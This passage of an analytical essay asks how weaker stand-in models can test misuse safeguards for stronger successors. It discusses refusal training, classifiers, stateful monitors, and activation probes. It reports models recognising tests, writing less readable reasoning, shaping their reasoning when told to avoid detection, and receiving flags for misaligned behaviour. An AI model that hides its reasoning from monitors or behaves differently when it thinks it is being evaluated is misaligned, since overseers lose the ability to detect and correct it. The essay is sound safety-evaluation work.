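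A stand-in keeps the current model's reasoning ability, so it may leave an attacker to make connections that the successor would make unprompted. It may also fail to understand complicated disguised requests that the successor could follow. Both errors make safeguards look too strong. The output classifier is a partial exception, because it can check an answer in which the successor combines the pieces, whereas no safeguard can check what an attacker combines elsewhere. An experimenter could add the combined fact to the stand-in's documents, but would have to think of the combination first.

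### Reading a user's intent

OpenAI claims that Astra has "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", and some of its tests support this. Astra responded safely more often than earlier models in conversations about violence and self-harm where no single message revealed a harmful purpose. On SecureBio's BioTIER prompts, it refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

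If successors keep improving in this way, a stand-in will answer requests that the successor would recognise as harmful, and the safeguards will look too weak. But part of Astra's gain came from greater caution. It answered 95.3 percent of BioTIER's harmless prompts, while Sol answered 99 percent. In OpenAI's own biology tests, safe responses to the most severe prompts rose from 94.3 to 99.8 percent, but the share of harmless prompts the model handled without refusing needlessly fell from 98.9 to 97.8 percent.

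Stronger models don't always refuse more accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards it has in public use. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. It did better than Claude Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance. A developer whose safeguards fail in tests with a stand-in therefore shouldn't assume that the stronger model will have the judgement to refuse the requests those safeguards miss.

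### One request instead of dozens

OpenAI expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help with problems, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of its biology safeguards. Refusals, blocks and bans slow attackers down each time they return for help. A successor model that could do most of the work from one request would leave fewer opportunities to stop them.

Models can already work this way in cybersecurity. Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system after receiving a prompt that stated the goal, and OpenAI did not let the supervising experts offer ideas or steer the research. In biology, the comparable evidence comes from computer work, in which SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol.

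The effect on monitoring depends on what the monitor reads. In the earlier invented example, a monitor with a 10 percent chance of flagging each request had a 72 percent chance of catching an attacker who needed 12 requests. With one request, the chance is 10 percent. But suppose that request leads the agent to make 50 tool calls, and the monitor has an independent 3 percent chance of flagging each one. Its chance of raising at least one flag is then 78 percent:

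1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A monitor that reads the agent's actions could therefore have more evidence than before, but this helps only if it acts in time. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions runs while the agent works, and the company warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Learning from hazardous documents doesn't make a stand-in able to persist through hours of work. A larger token limit helps somewhat, but a question-and-answer test still wouldn't measure persistence. Such a test makes a monitor that reads only requests look stronger than it is.

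### Practical skill and new ideas

OpenAI expects novices to struggle most with laboratory skills, especially tacit practical knowledge. It expects the main obstacles for experts trying to create a new threat to include creative ideas and biological design. Text about known hazards is a poor source of this knowledge or these ideas and designs. An experimenter could pay specialists to write down some of their practical knowledge, but couldn't get ideas that no one has had yet this way.

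The practical knowledge of recent models has also become harder to measure. Astra scored 63 percent on OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test, but 90 percent when OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers. Its real ability could lie anywhere between the two, so the test does little to help a developer decide how much skill a stand-in should have.

OpenAI has clearer results on biological design. It tested Astra on four prediction tasks, three of which used unpublished laboratory data that a model can't have memorised. The table shows the three tasks for which OpenAI's text gives both models' scores. Higher scores are better, and the thresholds are the provisional levels at which OpenAI would be concerned about its Critical level.

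| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral carrier assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which viruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also missed the threshold on the fourth task, even though it was far better than Sol at cyberattacks. These results show that one ability can improve a lot while another hardly changes.

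Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 shows a similar limit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging whether an idea was new. For now, it seems to speed up experts' work more than it supplies workable new ideas.

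If a successor overcomes these limits, its answers may describe hazards that are missing from the classifiers' training data and the developer's list of forbidden subjects. A stand-in that repeats known hazards would make the classifiers look more effective than they are. If the stand-in also lacks the successor's practical skill, it may get as many answers past the safeguards as the successor, but each answer would be less useful to an attacker, so the developer would underestimate the harm.

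### Recognising a test

Models sometimes conclude that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

These mentions are becoming more common. When OpenAI had two models continue the same past coding tasks, evaluation awareness appeared in the reasoning of 9.6 percent of Astra's attempts and 2.8 percent of Sol's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Partly for this reason, Apollo said Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

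The increase has continued since September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reads Google's safety report as showing much higher awareness in that model, with mixed evidence about whether this awareness affected the results.

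Studies of smaller open models differ on how predictable the increase is. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness grew with model size according to a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple, steady rise within the families it examined, and objects that the earlier study typically covered only one or two sizes per family.

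A stronger model may also use different clues to recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied models of up to about 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones mostly recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. If this pattern extends to frontier models, changing a test's format might hide it from a weak stand-in but not from the successor. Singh and Chaudhary's remedy, which combines rewritten prompts with changes to the model's activations, changed the models' behaviour on about 71 percent of 200 prompts. However, altering activations would interfere with any activation probe under test.

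Evaluation awareness could bias a safeguard test in either direction. A successor might refuse more requests in tests than it does with real users, so even testing it directly would overstate its safety. It might also take less care because it treats the situation as artificial. OpenAI raises both possibilities. A separate output classifier classifies the same text the same way whether or not the guarded model detects a test.

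Activation probes are less protected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six models, and in all of them a linear probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. A misuse probe whose threshold was set using test prompts might therefore perform differently on real traffic.

### Less readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this text for signs of harm. Monitorability is the extent to which monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

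OpenAI compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone, but harder from its reasoning alone and, in most comparisons, from both together. Much of the added difficulty came from shorter written reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this a warning sign because a model that can control its reasoning may be able to make it uninformative.

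The company said these findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. It saw no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. AISI found abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeded.

Future designs could make models even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

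If a stand-in's reasoning is easier to read than the stronger model's, tests on the stand-in would overestimate how well a reasoning monitor works. The experimenter can estimate the error by running the monitor with and without the reasoning. If detection drops sharply without it, the safeguard depends on readable reasoning, which the stronger model may lack.

### Refusals trained by new methods

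Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks came at least partly from new training. Half of the attack prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests came from an attack model that produced no training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. A stand-in built from Sol would have kept Sol's weaker refusals, so it would have made the next generation's safeguards look weaker than they were.

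With the next release, however, OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Newer training doesn't guarantee stronger refusals, so a developer can't correct a stand-in's result by assuming that refusals steadily improve.

A successor may also have more than one refusal boundary. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use biology requests under a stricter setting for high-risk situations. A stand-in with one fixed boundary can't show how well the developer would choose between settings.

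### When testing one layer is enough

A stand-in doesn't need to resemble the successor in every respect if the experimenter wants to test only one layer. Developers already test layers separately. For example, OpenAI measured Astra's refusals with its classifiers switched off.

This reply works best for an output classifier that the developer plans to keep. The classifier reads text, so its decision doesn't depend on whether a stand-in, a specialist or the successor wrote it. If it misses a clearly hazardous answer from the stand-in, the developer has found a real gap, because a successor able to write the same answer could get it past the classifier too. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only answers the stand-in can write.

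The reply doesn't work for activation probes that the developer will retrain or for refusals that the developer will train by another method. It also fails for monitoring across conversations, because the requests that reach the monitor depend on the model's reasoning, the length of its work and the usefulness of its answers.

Testing layers separately can't show how often they fail together. Suppose two layers are tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests and each misses 10. The expected number of requests that get past both is 0.1 if the misses are unrelated, but 10 if both layers miss the same ones, and the separate test scores are identical in either case. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

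### Other ways to look ahead

A developer may already have a stronger model that it has not released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, before internal use and before public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Before releasing such a model, the developer could put its current classifiers around it and pay testers to attack them. The test would include the model's real reasoning, planning and evaluation awareness.

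The main drawback of testing with an unreleased model is the short warning. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card only 75 days after Astra's, whereas a developer can build a stand-in before it starts training the successor. An unreleased model's refusal training may also be unfinished, and outsiders can test the model only if the developer lets them. Because the model differs from the current one in many ways, the cause of a failure may be unclear. With a stand-in, an experimenter can change the knowledge and keep most other things the same.

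Another option is to replay past conversations with the new model. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra and Sol each write a new ending, and used another model to imitate the tools. Astra's endings received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol's received 73. When a judge had to pick the genuine ending, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. A developer could replay misuse attempts the same way. But the earlier turns come from conversations with older models, so the method can't show what attackers would ask after receiving better answers.

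People can also stand in for the successor. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes control evaluations, in which human testers devise strategies that an AI might use to defeat safety measures. For misuse safeguards, specialists could write the answers they expect a successor to give, and the developer could run its output classifier on them. This avoids the limits of current models, but specialists can't write large numbers of answers or anticipate every new idea, and the developer would have to protect the hazardous text.

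Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI institute, described a similar limit in safety work more broadly. Transformer quotes him as calling work on today's less capable models "helpful but insufficient" for much more advanced ones. The table lists what a stand-in leaves out and how each omission is likely to affect a test.

| Difference in the successor | Layer most affected | How the stand-in makes safeguards look |
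|---|---|---|
| Joins harmless facts and follows complex disguises | Refusal training and stateful monitoring | Too strong |
| Reads intent better | Refusal training | Too weak, if the improvement is real |
| Works for hours from one request | Stateful monitoring and account bans | Too strong, especially if monitors read only requests |
| Has more practical skill | No single layer; mainly the estimate of harm | Too strong, because each answer that gets through does more harm |
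| Produces workable new ideas | Refusal training and classifiers | Too strong, though recent models show little of this ability |
| Recognises tests more often | Refusal training and activation probes | Too strong or too weak |
| Writes less readable reasoning | Monitors that read reasoning | Too strong |
| Has refusals trained by new methods | Refusal training | Too strong or too weak |
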